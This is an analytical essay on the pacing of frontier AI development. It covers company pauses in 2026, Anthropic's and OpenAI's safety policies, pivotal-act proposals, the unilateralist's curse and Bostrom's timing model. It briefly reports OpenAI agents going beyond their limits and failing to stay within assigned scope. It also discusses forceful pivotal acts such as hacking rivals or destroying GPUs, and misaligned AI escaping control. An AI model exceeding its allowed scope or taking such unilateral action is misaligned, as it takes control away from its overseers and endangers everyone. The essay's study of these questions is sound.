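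### Whether powerful AI is coming anyway

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects the premise that someone is bound to build transformative AI. "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable," he writes, because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others, and companies pursue what is profitable.

Even if powerful AI is certain to arrive, its date is not fixed, and Amodei accepts this. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided that developers used the time for alignment. That is hard to reconcile with his January essay, which Häggström criticizes for insisting that pushing capabilities forward was the only option. By Amodei's own reasoning, a company that brings the date forward by a year does harm, even if someone else would eventually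 have built the same thing.

The first step is more convincing when it concerns a single company. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If one of them stopped for good, a rival would probably reach the same level fairly soon. The rival might take longer than the present gap suggests, because followers learn from the leader's models and would have less to copy.

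Those figures also show that the next developer in line is another American company. A Chinese company would come first only if several American companies stopped together. Fear of authoritarian AI is therefore a weak reason for one American company to refuse to slow down, but a better reason to worry about a long slowdown that covers all American companies and leaves China out.

### How much safer the careful company is

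Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI because they felt its leadership did not take these issues seriously. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he called the four years since "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of building AI. He said Anthropic had shown its commitment by investing early in mechanistic interpretability, which examines the inside of a model to find out why it behaves as it does.

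The comparison has no control group. OpenAI has spent those years competing with Anthropic, so we can't tell from its conduct what it would have done if Anthropic had never existed. It may have been more careful because of Anthropic's example, or less careful because of the competition.

Anthropic has at times put caution ahead of its competitive position, which a company that cared only about winning would be unlikely to do. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is otherwise hostile to the company, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June 2026.

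But a company can be the most careful in its industry and still be only a little safer than the next one. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has had incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has also had to repair over 18,000 security flaws it found in its own systems. Amodei considers that number typical of what AI tools are finding at other companies. The poor grades that the Future of Life Institute gave the whole industry in 2025 also suggest that the most careful company may not be much safer than the rest.

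Any developer can also believe that it is the careful one. In Tan's model, players who each thought their own AGI safer than their rival's had more reason to deploy first, even if they were wrong. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that although Amodei promises to stop if he concludes that AI can't be built safely, he doesn't explain why he thinks it can be, or why he would notice if it couldn't.

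### A worked example

Suppose that the first transformative AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if an ordinary company builds it, and a 10% chance if a careful company does. The careful company has a 25% chance of being first. Its participation then reduces the overall risk by

25% × 10 points = 2.5 points

The company's presence may also make everyone hurry. If having less time adds three percentage points to the risk no matter who wins, that increase more than cancels the gain.

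| Case | Risk if the careful company is first | Risk if another company is first | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The careful company stays out | – | 20% | 20% |
| It takes part and changes nothing else | 10% | 20% | 17.5% |
| It also speeds everyone up | 13% | 23% | 20.5% |
| It also makes its rivals one point safer | 13% | 22% | 19.75% |

The ten-point difference counts only in the quarter of cases in which the careful company wins, while the lost time counts in all of them, so a small effect on the whole industry can outweigh a large difference between two companies. Good influence matters so much for the same reason. In the example, the careful company can offset the net harm of half a point by making its rivals just two thirds of a point safer.

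The gain from displacement also depends on which company would otherwise have won. If half the likely winners were just as careful, the gain would fall from 2.5 points to 1.25. The case for taking part may therefore rest more on a company's influence than on its chance of being first.

### Whether a careful company speeds everyone up

Amodei recognises the conflict. He writes that a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field", though he does not say by how much.

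Holden Karnofsky had counted a successful and careful AI lab among the things that could reduce the risk. In an online exchange that began in 2023, a critic replied that a lab that stays at the frontier puts pressure on the front-runner, which speeds up research and makes careless deployment more likely. Karnofsky agreed that such a lab would have this effect but expected it to be small, because many companies were competing and would feel that pressure whatever any one of them did.

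The critic argued that hardly any other developers were close to OpenAI and Anthropic at the time, and that without Anthropic, OpenAI could have released its products more slowly. The critic guessed that in nine months Anthropic had shortened the time to transformative AI by three to five months, mostly because OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner than it otherwise would have. The effect would probably grow, since releasing products earlier also attracts money and talent sooner.

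Karnofsky thought that this confused releasing products with making research progress. He argued that if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, its research would have continued, and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it appeared. Policymakers would also have begun to pay attention later, which matters to anyone who hopes that regulation will slow AI down. The critic considered three to five months a lower bound, because each acceleration causes others. Karnofsky replied that the investment and publicity would have come eventually, so bringing them forward by three months should not bring transformative AI forward by more than three months.

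Neither of them could observe what would have happened without Anthropic, but their disagreement is large enough to change the result of the worked example. If the world lost five months because of Anthropic, and each lost month added half a point of risk, the total would be 2.5 points, which would exactly cancel the gain from displacement. If it lost only one month, most of the gain would remain.

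Karnofsky also said that his view had changed with the circumstances. In mid-2022, before ChatGPT, he worried about this kind of acceleration. After ChatGPT set off the boom, he thought one more competitor made less difference, though he remained ambivalent. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026), thinks other companies will struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. If he is right, Karnofsky's point about a crowded field has lost some of its force, because competitive pressure from one of two leaders is harder to replace.

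Anthropic itself has become faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, in large part because AI was helping with the work. The estimate doesn't measure how much Anthropic speeds up anyone else, but the company's own pace is now a larger part of the problem.

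Closing Anthropic would not undo any acceleration it has already caused. Whether the company should have been founded is a separate question from whether it should continue or slow down now. Premise 4 concerns only what happens if a developer holds back from now on, which it can do without leaving the frontier.

### Setting norms and informing policy

The September essay gave rivals an example to follow. Anthropic committed to "embedded evaluators", outside experts with much the same access as employees, who check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. OpenAI probably wouldn't have done this so quickly if no competitor had gone first.

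The promise has been hard to keep. thezvi praises both companies for letting evaluators in but says that neither has given them as much access as an employee has, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. His more basic objection is that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as towards better safety. If even the industry's best safety practices are badly inadequate, as he believes, that is a bad trade, especially since a company could set the same example from second place.

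Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices made the difference, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but he is describing his own company's influence, and thezvi suspects some candidates name a practice mainly to show they will fit in.

The claim about policy has better evidence on both sides. The critic in the exchange with Karnofsky predicted that a successful careful lab would resist any rule that substantially slowed it down, because it has to attract investors and talented staff. In 2026 Anthropic partly did the opposite. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* warned that political institutions move far more slowly than AI, and in November he proposed legislation to address this. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers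 Warn* (2026) reports that under the proposal the government could block models it judged unsafe, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei also wants states to remain free to go further than federal law in most areas.

The critic was right that Anthropic's support would have limits, and about where they would fall. The company wants rules that would slow it down together with its rivals, but not a rule that would stop AI development. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban superintelligent AI, and Casar renewed the call for it in response to Amodei's essay.

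Karpf argues instead that the public should not leave it to Amodei to set the pace, even if his concern is sincere. He thinks Anthropic is currently winning the race, and he notes that it was preparing to sell shares to the public while telling investors about a $30 trillion market. His argument is a good reason for governments to get information from several sources, but it does not make a frontier developer's information any less useful.

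### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The displacement argument also appears in the rules that companies set for themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires further safeguards as its models reach specified levels of capability and risk. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready. Under version 3.0, in force since February 2026, that pledge no longer applies when Anthropic has no significant lead over its competitors.

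The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a related exception. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, and it must announce the adjustment publicly.

The argument is that a company that pauses while its rivals carry on loses customers, researchers and influence, and the dangerous capability arrives anyway. Anthropic gave investors a similar warning before its share sale, saying in a filing quoted by Tech Trenches that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

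But an exception that is reasonable for one company can leave nobody bound if every company adopts it. Suppose three companies are a month apart and each will pause only if it leads by at least three months. None of them will have to pause, however dangerous the next model is, even if all three would welcome a joint pause. Since Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, an exception for companies without a significant lead could apply most of the time. Tech Trenches made a similar complaint about an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept".

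OpenAI's exception makes more sense for misuse than for misalignment. If a rival has already released a model that helps people make biological weapons, anyone who wants that help can get it from the rival, so OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm. But if a rival has released a misaligned system that might escape control, releasing a second one adds to the danger. A rival's release could therefore justify relaxing some safeguards against misuse, but not precautions against losing control.

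A company may still pause under either exception. The exceptions only remove or weaken an obligation, so when a company has no significant lead, its leaders decide what it does. In 2026 some of those leaders chose to stop.

### The pauses of 2026

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and in September it paused further training of its most capable ones. Both pauses followed incidents in which its AI agents had gone beyond their limits. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its assigned scope in internal tests.

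Anthropic's pause came later and, according to Amodei, did not follow an incident. In November he announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. The company meant to use the delay of at least six weeks to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

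To limit its pace, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei calls this an experiment.

Anthropic's delay is limited as evidence. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. Tech Trenches still believes the delay was real, because Anthropic had mentioned a postponement of more than a month in its October filing, where a false statement would have carried legal risk.

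The delay also covers only part of the company's work. Smaller research projects continued and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The frontier may therefore advance only slightly later than it would have.

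The company's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because a major index was adding the company at that day's close and index funds had to buy the shares.

### Pledges without a speed limit

The companies made joint commitments in the same months, but these were weaker than the pauses. Amodei's September essay links its slogan to an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Such a letter can make it easier for a leader to slow down without looking weak, but it can't force anyone to. Altman and Musk supported Amodei's call, though Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed his whole plan. Musk thought research was unlikely to slow down, and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little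 to reduce the dangers of using a system inside the company that built it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence went further in one respect, because Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia all signed it. According to Gan, each company is to have internal controls on its models, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no penalties and leaves any law for later, and a company could keep every promise in it while racing as fast as before.

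Governments have shown less interest in slowing down than the companies have. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected the idea, while China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Government support matters because a company can take only the first of Amodei's three steps, embedded evaluators, alone. The other two are coordination within democracies and coordination with authoritarian states, and he says some forms of coordination within democracies would need government support for legal reasons.

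### Whether a leader can stop

The pauses show that a leading company can stop part of its work for some weeks despite competition. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so while competing closely with each other, and neither collapsed or immediately lost its place at the frontier. This contradicts any company's claim that competition leaves it no choice at all.

The pauses do not show that a leader could stop for a year. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in this race, and a pause that long would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. The pauses also do not show how rivals will respond. If a less careful company used the time to get ahead, this might not become visible until the next generation of models appeared in 2027. The others may instead have slowed down a little because the leaders did. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint achieves something, though far less than a rule for everyone.

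OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence of restraint than they appear. A company that has just lost control of its agents has to repair the fault before it can safely continue, and customers and officials press it to do so. It can also justify stopping to investors more easily than a company that stops before anything has gone wrong. Anthropic's delay is a better test of whether a leading company can hold back before a failure, but outsiders can't check it.

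The evidence supports premise 4 for short delays, especially by a company that is ahead of its rivals. The premise becomes doubtful for longer delays by a company acting alone, because a rival a few months behind would have time to overtake it. However, that rival may not be much less careful, in which case the displacement argument fails.

The order of the competitors also affects what a government could do. Six weeks is only about 12% to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese developers. The rivals that make a longer pause hard for an American company are mostly other American companies, which an American law could slow down at the same time.

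## Deploying alone to prevent a worse deployment

A careful developer that deploys first prevents a worse deployment only while its rivals stay behind. To prevent one permanently, it would have to use its system to stop those rivals. Some writers on AI risk think the first project to build an aligned AGI would have to do this, because another project would otherwise soon build a misaligned one that kills everyone. If they are right, premise 4 is false, and a developer that holds back allows that catastrophe to happen.

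### What a pivotal act is

Researchers usually call such a deployment a pivotal act. *Pivotal act*, an entry on the alignment theory reference site Arbital, defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice, researchers use the term for events that secure a win for humanity or drastically raise the chance of one. The entry compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, red if they turn out well and black if they turn out badly. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 10% to 90% is pivotal, while one that raises it from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal. The definition is deliberately narrow because researchers could otherwise call almost any work on AI pivotal by pointing to some indirect benefit.

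This definition does not require force. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the scans at 10,000 times normal speed, so each could do about 27 years of alignment research in a day.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses "pivotal act" more narrowly, to mean an act that prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. His usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that train and run AI systems. He says he doesn't advocate this, and chose it because it would require a slightly more powerful AI than a pivotal act needs. Any such act would require a decisive strategic advantage, at least briefly.

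### Why gradual measures might not be enough

Yudkowsky argues that the leading developer has limited time to act. He expects that two years after it becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Chips are widely available and algorithms keep improving, so weaker and weaker actors can build AGI. If all the powerful developers agreed to hold back, they would only postpone the danger unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. Building a weak, safe system wouldn't end the danger either, because someone else could still build a dangerous one.

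Yudkowsky thinks there is no "pivotal weak act", meaning a way to stop every other project with an AI too weak to be dangerous. If people could stop the other projects without AGI, they could do it now. If they need an AI to do something no human could work out how to do, that AI will also be able to do enormous harm. Its developer would have to align it in advance, because they couldn't practice an act like burning the world's chips.

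Even if people can't prevent a worse deployment now, it doesn't follow that only a dangerous AI could. Governments may be able to restrict AI development but unwilling to, and they could become willing as evidence of danger builds up. A fairly weak AI could also help them check that others were keeping to an agreement. Yudkowsky expects such measures to be too weak to stop every project in time.

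He thinks nobody is on course to align a system that could carry out a pivotal act, and he isn't advising anyone to deploy whatever system they have. He would accept one with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people, but he wants "justifiable cause to believe" that it would not kill everyone.

Whether such a risk is worth taking depends on the alternative. If the act has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a successful act still leaves a 10% risk, the total risk is

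0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55%

If catastrophe is almost certain without the act, as Yudkowsky believes, the act would therefore greatly reduce the risk. But if the risk without the act is 10%, near the median in the surveys that Gan cites, the act would raise the risk by 45 percentage points.

The same premise can also support regulation rather than acting alone. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* agrees that one aligned AGI would not make anyone safe if others could still build unaligned ones. Since the leading companies apparently don't plan a pivotal act, it recommends global regulation of hardware and data instead.

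### Critch's objections

The AI researcher Andrew Critch objects to plans in which an AGI company forcibly shuts down all other AGI projects. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he defines force to include any method that violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. For example, a company might hack its competitors, destroy their hardware with tiny robots, run automated media campaigns against them, or threaten to do these things unless they shut down.

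Much of the harm Critch expects would come before anyone could carry out the plan. The company would have to hire people who tolerate a highly adversarial stance toward the rest of the world. These employees would find it hard to cooperate with other institutions, and as the company grew, they would come to distrust new colleagues who might not accept the plan. If they gained control of a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves. In a follow-up post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch adds that a chief executive would also have reason to fear such employees, since one might secretly take an AGI and use it against the company.

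The company would have a strong motive for secrecy, but staff change jobs, so rivals would probably find out. The rivals might then fear for their physical safety, and they would have a new reason to reach AGI first.

This harm can outweigh the benefit of the act because it happens whether or not the company gets to act. For example, a company might have a 20% chance of getting to act, in a world that otherwise faces a 70% risk of catastrophe. If the act lowers the risk to 55% and the plan changes nothing else, the overall risk falls to 67%. But if fear of the plan raises the risk to 75% in the cases where the company never acts, the overall risk is 71%, slightly higher than with no plan.

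Critch agrees with proponents of pivotal acts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other AGI projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. But he denies that the first company to build AGI must therefore stop the other projects itself. Well before it builds AGI, the company will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible. Those outsiders could then help regulate AI.

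Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as devices that disable computers with an electromagnetic pulse, but he objects to AGI companies building them. In what he calls a pivotal process, several states and companies would each install part of a shared defence, including pulse emitters and a much more secure internet. He admits this would be very difficult to coordinate, but considers it safer because it could be done piece by piece, with no single company or AI controlling all of it.

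### Replies to Critch

A commenter on Critch's first post replied that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." The commenter thought supporters of pivotal acts had considered regulation but had little hope of persuading global institutions to act. The commenter also agreed with Critch that advocating aggressive unilateral action is harmful.

The pauses and pledges of 2026 partly support both sides. Evidence of danger has changed what companies do and propose, but it has not yet led to a system that could stop a determined developer.

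In the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky replied that Critch's alternative sounded less frightening mainly because it was vague. He asked who would control the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. Critch's proposal needs answers to these questions. Still, states that jointly controlled the emitters could restrain one another, and rivals have less to fear from a defence they help to run than from one a competitor builds in secret.

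Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, pointed out that "safer" can mean less likely to cause a disaster or less likely to be followed by one. A cautious project may be safer in the first sense but more dangerous in the second, because someone else may cause the disaster. He compared this to the US Food and Drug Administration blocking COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which prevented harm from the tests but allowed much greater harm from the lack of testing. Bensinger expected AGI to destroy the world within a few years of its invention unless a pivotal act or process came first. He therefore worried that extra steps would slow careful projects, which he already expected to be slower than careless ones.

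He also wanted people to look for milder acts. In the discussion of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he suggested using AGI to run thousands of fast digital copies of the best human thinkers, who could watch other AGI projects and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. This would destroy much less property, but rivals would still have to accept one project's decisions about which of their systems were dangerous.

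Another participant thought that the term "pivotal act" leads people to overlook many small changes that could together make the world safer. This person gave planned pivotal acts a 2–5% chance of being the solution, and Bensinger gave pivotal processes about the same chance. Bensinger argued that even someone who saw only a 10% chance that humanity would need a pivotal act should not make the idea shameful to discuss. That is a good reason for researchers to study such acts openly, but it does not address Critch's main objection, which is to AGI companies that intend to carry one out.

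Another commenter challenged a premise that Critch and Yudkowsky share, arguing that if the first AGI were safe, its developer could use it to make people harder to harm without shutting anyone down. For example, the developer could use it to produce vaccines quickly, deter attacks and help rivals reach agreements. The commenter later conceded that a less cautious project might outgrow the safe one.

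### The unilateralist's curse

A developer that thinks it should act alone also has to ask why nobody else has done so. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider cases where any one of several actors can take a step that affects everyone. They imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one judges that it would do more good than harm and goes ahead, so the most optimistic country decides for all of them. Harmful steps therefore happen too often, even if every actor cares only about the common good. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

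In their model, each actor estimates the value of the step with a random, independent error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the step is in fact harmful and each of *N* actors has a probability *p* of misjudging it, the chance that at least one acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If *p*, each actor's chance of going ahead, is 10%, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41% with five actors, 65% with ten, and 88% with twenty.

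The value of *p* depends on how obvious the harm is. If errors follow a normal distribution and the harm is as large as one standard deviation of the errors, *p* is about 16%, and with four actors the chance that at least one of them errs this badly is about 50%. Developers read much of the same research, so their errors are not independent. If five developers always made the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 10%. Shared errors therefore weaken the curse, but they also make agreement among developers less reassuring.

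A developer considering a pivotal act can overestimate the safety of its own system or the danger from everyone else's. Either mistake makes acting seem more justified, and the first developer to act will probably have made at least one of them. Joseph Rotblat made the second. In 1939 he realised that uranium could produce a chain reaction and at first resolved to tell no one. Once the war began, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which, according to Bostrom et al., set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

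### How to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors should reduce their willingness to act alone by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They describe three ways to do this.

The first option is to share evidence and reasoning before deciding. This may resolve the disagreement, but it takes time, and some information is dangerous to share. It would also require a company that planned to disable its rivals to reveal that plan to them.

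The second way works even in secret. A careful bidder at an auction bids less than its own estimate, because the winner is usually whoever overestimated the most. A developer can likewise ask what the step would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an estimate should be before anyone acts, assuming that true values and estimation errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. If four actors use that threshold for a step whose true value is −1, the chance that any of them takes it falls from about 50% to 9%. If the true value is +1, the chance that someone acts also falls, from more than 99% to 94%, so they miss a few good opportunities.

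The third way is for actors to keep their own opinions but let the group decide. They can follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or act only if they think they would win one. Microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they stopped recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its dangers together. They agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following February.

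The choice of rule matters a great deal. Here are the chances that a step goes ahead with five independent actors:

| Case | Chance that each actor is in favour | Any one may act | A majority must agree | All must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful step | 10% | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| Good step, judged well | 90% | Over 99.9% | 99% | 59% |
| Good step, shared reluctance | 30% | 83% | 16% | 0.2% |

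The majority rule does best if the actors judge well, since it blocks almost every harmful step and few good ones. Requiring everyone to agree can lead to what Bostrom and colleagues call unilateral spoiling. If five states must all approve a good treaty and each has a 10% chance of misjudging it, the treaty fails 41% of the time. Critch's pivotal process would face this problem if any one state could block it, and would have a better chance if most states could go ahead without the few that refuse.

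AGI developers might also be the wrong group to vote on deployment, because an organisation that thought AGI too dangerous may never have built one. A vote limited to those able to deploy it would therefore leave out many of the people most opposed. Bostrom and colleagues mention moral reasons to include everyone the decision affects, which raises the question of consent.

### When deference is a mistake

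Deferring to others is the wrong choice if they share a bias towards inaction. In the last row of the table, each actor has only a 30% chance of recognising a good step. A majority vote approves the step 16% of the time, while at least one actor would take it 83% of the time if each were free to act alone. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that conformity makes such a bias worse, and give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't.

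*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that a general rule against acting alone would mainly slow progress, because a bias towards inaction is already very common. People conform, stay loyal to their group and punish dissenters. The paper cites Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman and others who did great good against prevailing opinion. These examples show that always deferring would be a mistake, but people who acted alone and did harm may be easier to forget.

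*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains why it is often safe to let people act on their own judgement. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually send it for further tests despite signs of side effects, because many later stages exist to catch dangerous drugs. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where society has no such protection, which is typical of small risks of extreme disaster, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He writes that future AI falls into all three categories.

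To justify acting against the others, a developer therefore needs evidence of their bias beyond their disagreement. For example, they might lose money or face legal trouble if they agreed, or they might never have examined the developer's evidence. With ordinary AI products, competitors are probably biased towards release, since they gain by releasing early. With a pivotal act, companies might well hesitate for fear of the law or public anger. But they might also hesitate out of good judgement, because an AI that can disable the world's computers is extremely dangerous.

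### The desperation argument

A developer might accept all this and still reply that humanity is almost certain not to survive, so even a terrible gamble can only help. The arithmetic can seem to support this, since a gamble that raises the chance of survival from 1% to 3% triples it.

This reasoning needs a well-founded estimate of what happens without the gamble. Take someone who is 90% confident in the 1% figure but sees a 10% chance that it is far too pessimistic and the true figure is 40%. For this person, the overall chance of survival without the gamble is

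0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%

That is already better than 3%. Even a 6% chance of being that wrong would make the gamble a mistake. The unilateralist's curse is another reason for doubt, because the person most willing to gamble will often be the one with the lowest estimate of humanity's chances, and that estimate is probably too low.

The argument also requires that no better option exists. An actor that has ruled out ordinary regulation still has to compare the gamble with other plans that are unlikely to work, including a safer gamble or the same gamble a year later. Bensinger thought a pivotal act was very likely to be necessary, but his first rule for AGI projects was "do not destroy the world by your own hands". In his reply to Critch, he also warned against choosing a plan just because something must be done and "this is something".

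Finally, the gamble must not remove the other chances of success. An unlikely research project usually meets this condition, since other people can carry on if it fails. In the example, a project with a 3% chance of success would raise the total chance from 4.9% to about 7.8%. Deploying a superintelligence that might kill everyone doesn't meet the condition, because a bad result would end every other effort too, so the total would be only 3%.

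Yudkowsky, who is as pessimistic as almost anyone in the field, rejects the desperation argument. In "Death with Dignity", which he posted on April Fools' Day 2022 but many readers took seriously, he imagines someone who wants to act as if a clever scheme will work, though it almost certainly won't, because everyone will die otherwise. Yudkowsky answers that this person is planning for a more comfortable, imaginary situation instead of the real one. If humanity does survive, he expects the cause to be good luck that nobody predicted. People could use that luck only if they had kept their resources and judgement, and someone who has staked everything on one scheme may have neither.

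## The cost of waiting

Bostrom's argument for speed starts from the premise that old age and disease will otherwise kill everyone. This is much harder to dispute than the desperation argument's assumption that AI will otherwise do so. About 170,000 people die every day, or more than 60 million a year, and a superintelligence might be able to cure most diseases and reverse ageing. Premise 5 of the case against reckless plans is that the benefits lost by waiting, including these lives, do not outweigh the risk that waiting removes.

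### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who can expect to live only a few more months without a bypass operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many more years in better health. Whether to operate, and when, depends partly on how good those years would be and whether a more skilful surgeon will soon be available.

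The simplest version of his model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if the probability of failure, *x*, satisfies

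(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97.1%. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, perhaps because ageing turned out to be incurable, the limit would be 33.3%.

The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)

where m₀ is a person's yearly risk of death before the launch, m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful one, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. At a constant yearly risk *m*, life expectancy is 1/*m*, so m₀ is 1/40, or 2.5%, and m₁ is 1/1,400. If a launch raised life expectancy only to 60 years but made each year twice as good, the limit would be 66.7%.

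The limit stays high even if long lives are an unlikely result. If a successful launch has a 10% chance of bringing 1,400 years of life and otherwise brings 60, the average is 194 years and the limit is 79%. How long people could live without superintelligence matters more. If ordinary medical research could raise life expectancy to 700 years, the limit would fall to 50%. Bostrom works out how such a breakthrough would change the best launch date but does not estimate how likely one is.

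His *x* is also narrower than the risk of catastrophe, because it covers only human extinction. He suggests that even a 100% chance of misaligned superintelligence could be tolerable, since it might not kill everyone. The life-expectancy calculation would count a permanent tyranny as a success if people lived for centuries under it, and the model has no outcome worse than death.

### When another year is worth it

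In practice, people can also launch later, after more safety work. Bostrom assumes that this work removes a constant fraction *g* of the remaining risk each year. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where *r* is −ln(1 − *g*), the same rate of progress in continuous form. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and p* is about 19%. Here are the thresholds from this formula and the waits that Bostrom gives for different initial risks:

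| Risk removed each year | Launch when risk falls to | Wait if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Each year of waiting exposes everyone alive to a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. If the risk of the launch is 50% and a year of safety work removes a tenth of it, waiting a year lowers the risk by about five percentage points and is clearly worthwhile. Once the risk is down to 19%, another year lowers it by only about two points, which roughly equals the loss from people dying during that year.

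Moderate progress usually leads to the longest waits. Very fast progress removes most of the danger within two years, so the wait is short. If progress is very slow, a year of waiting lowers a 50% risk by only half a percentage point, which is too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. At 10% a year, waiting is worthwhile but takes a long time to lower the risk enough. Slow progress can still justify a long wait if a launch would almost certainly fail at the start. At an initial risk of 99%, even progress of 0.1% a year justifies waiting 58 years, and with no progress at all the best choice is never to launch.

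### Discounting and very long lives

These results treat a year of life in the 28th century as equal in value to next year. Bostrom relaxes this assumption, then makes two further changes. With safety progress of 10% a year, the waits become:

| Assumptions, each added to those above it | Risk starts at 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
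| Later years count 3% less per year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

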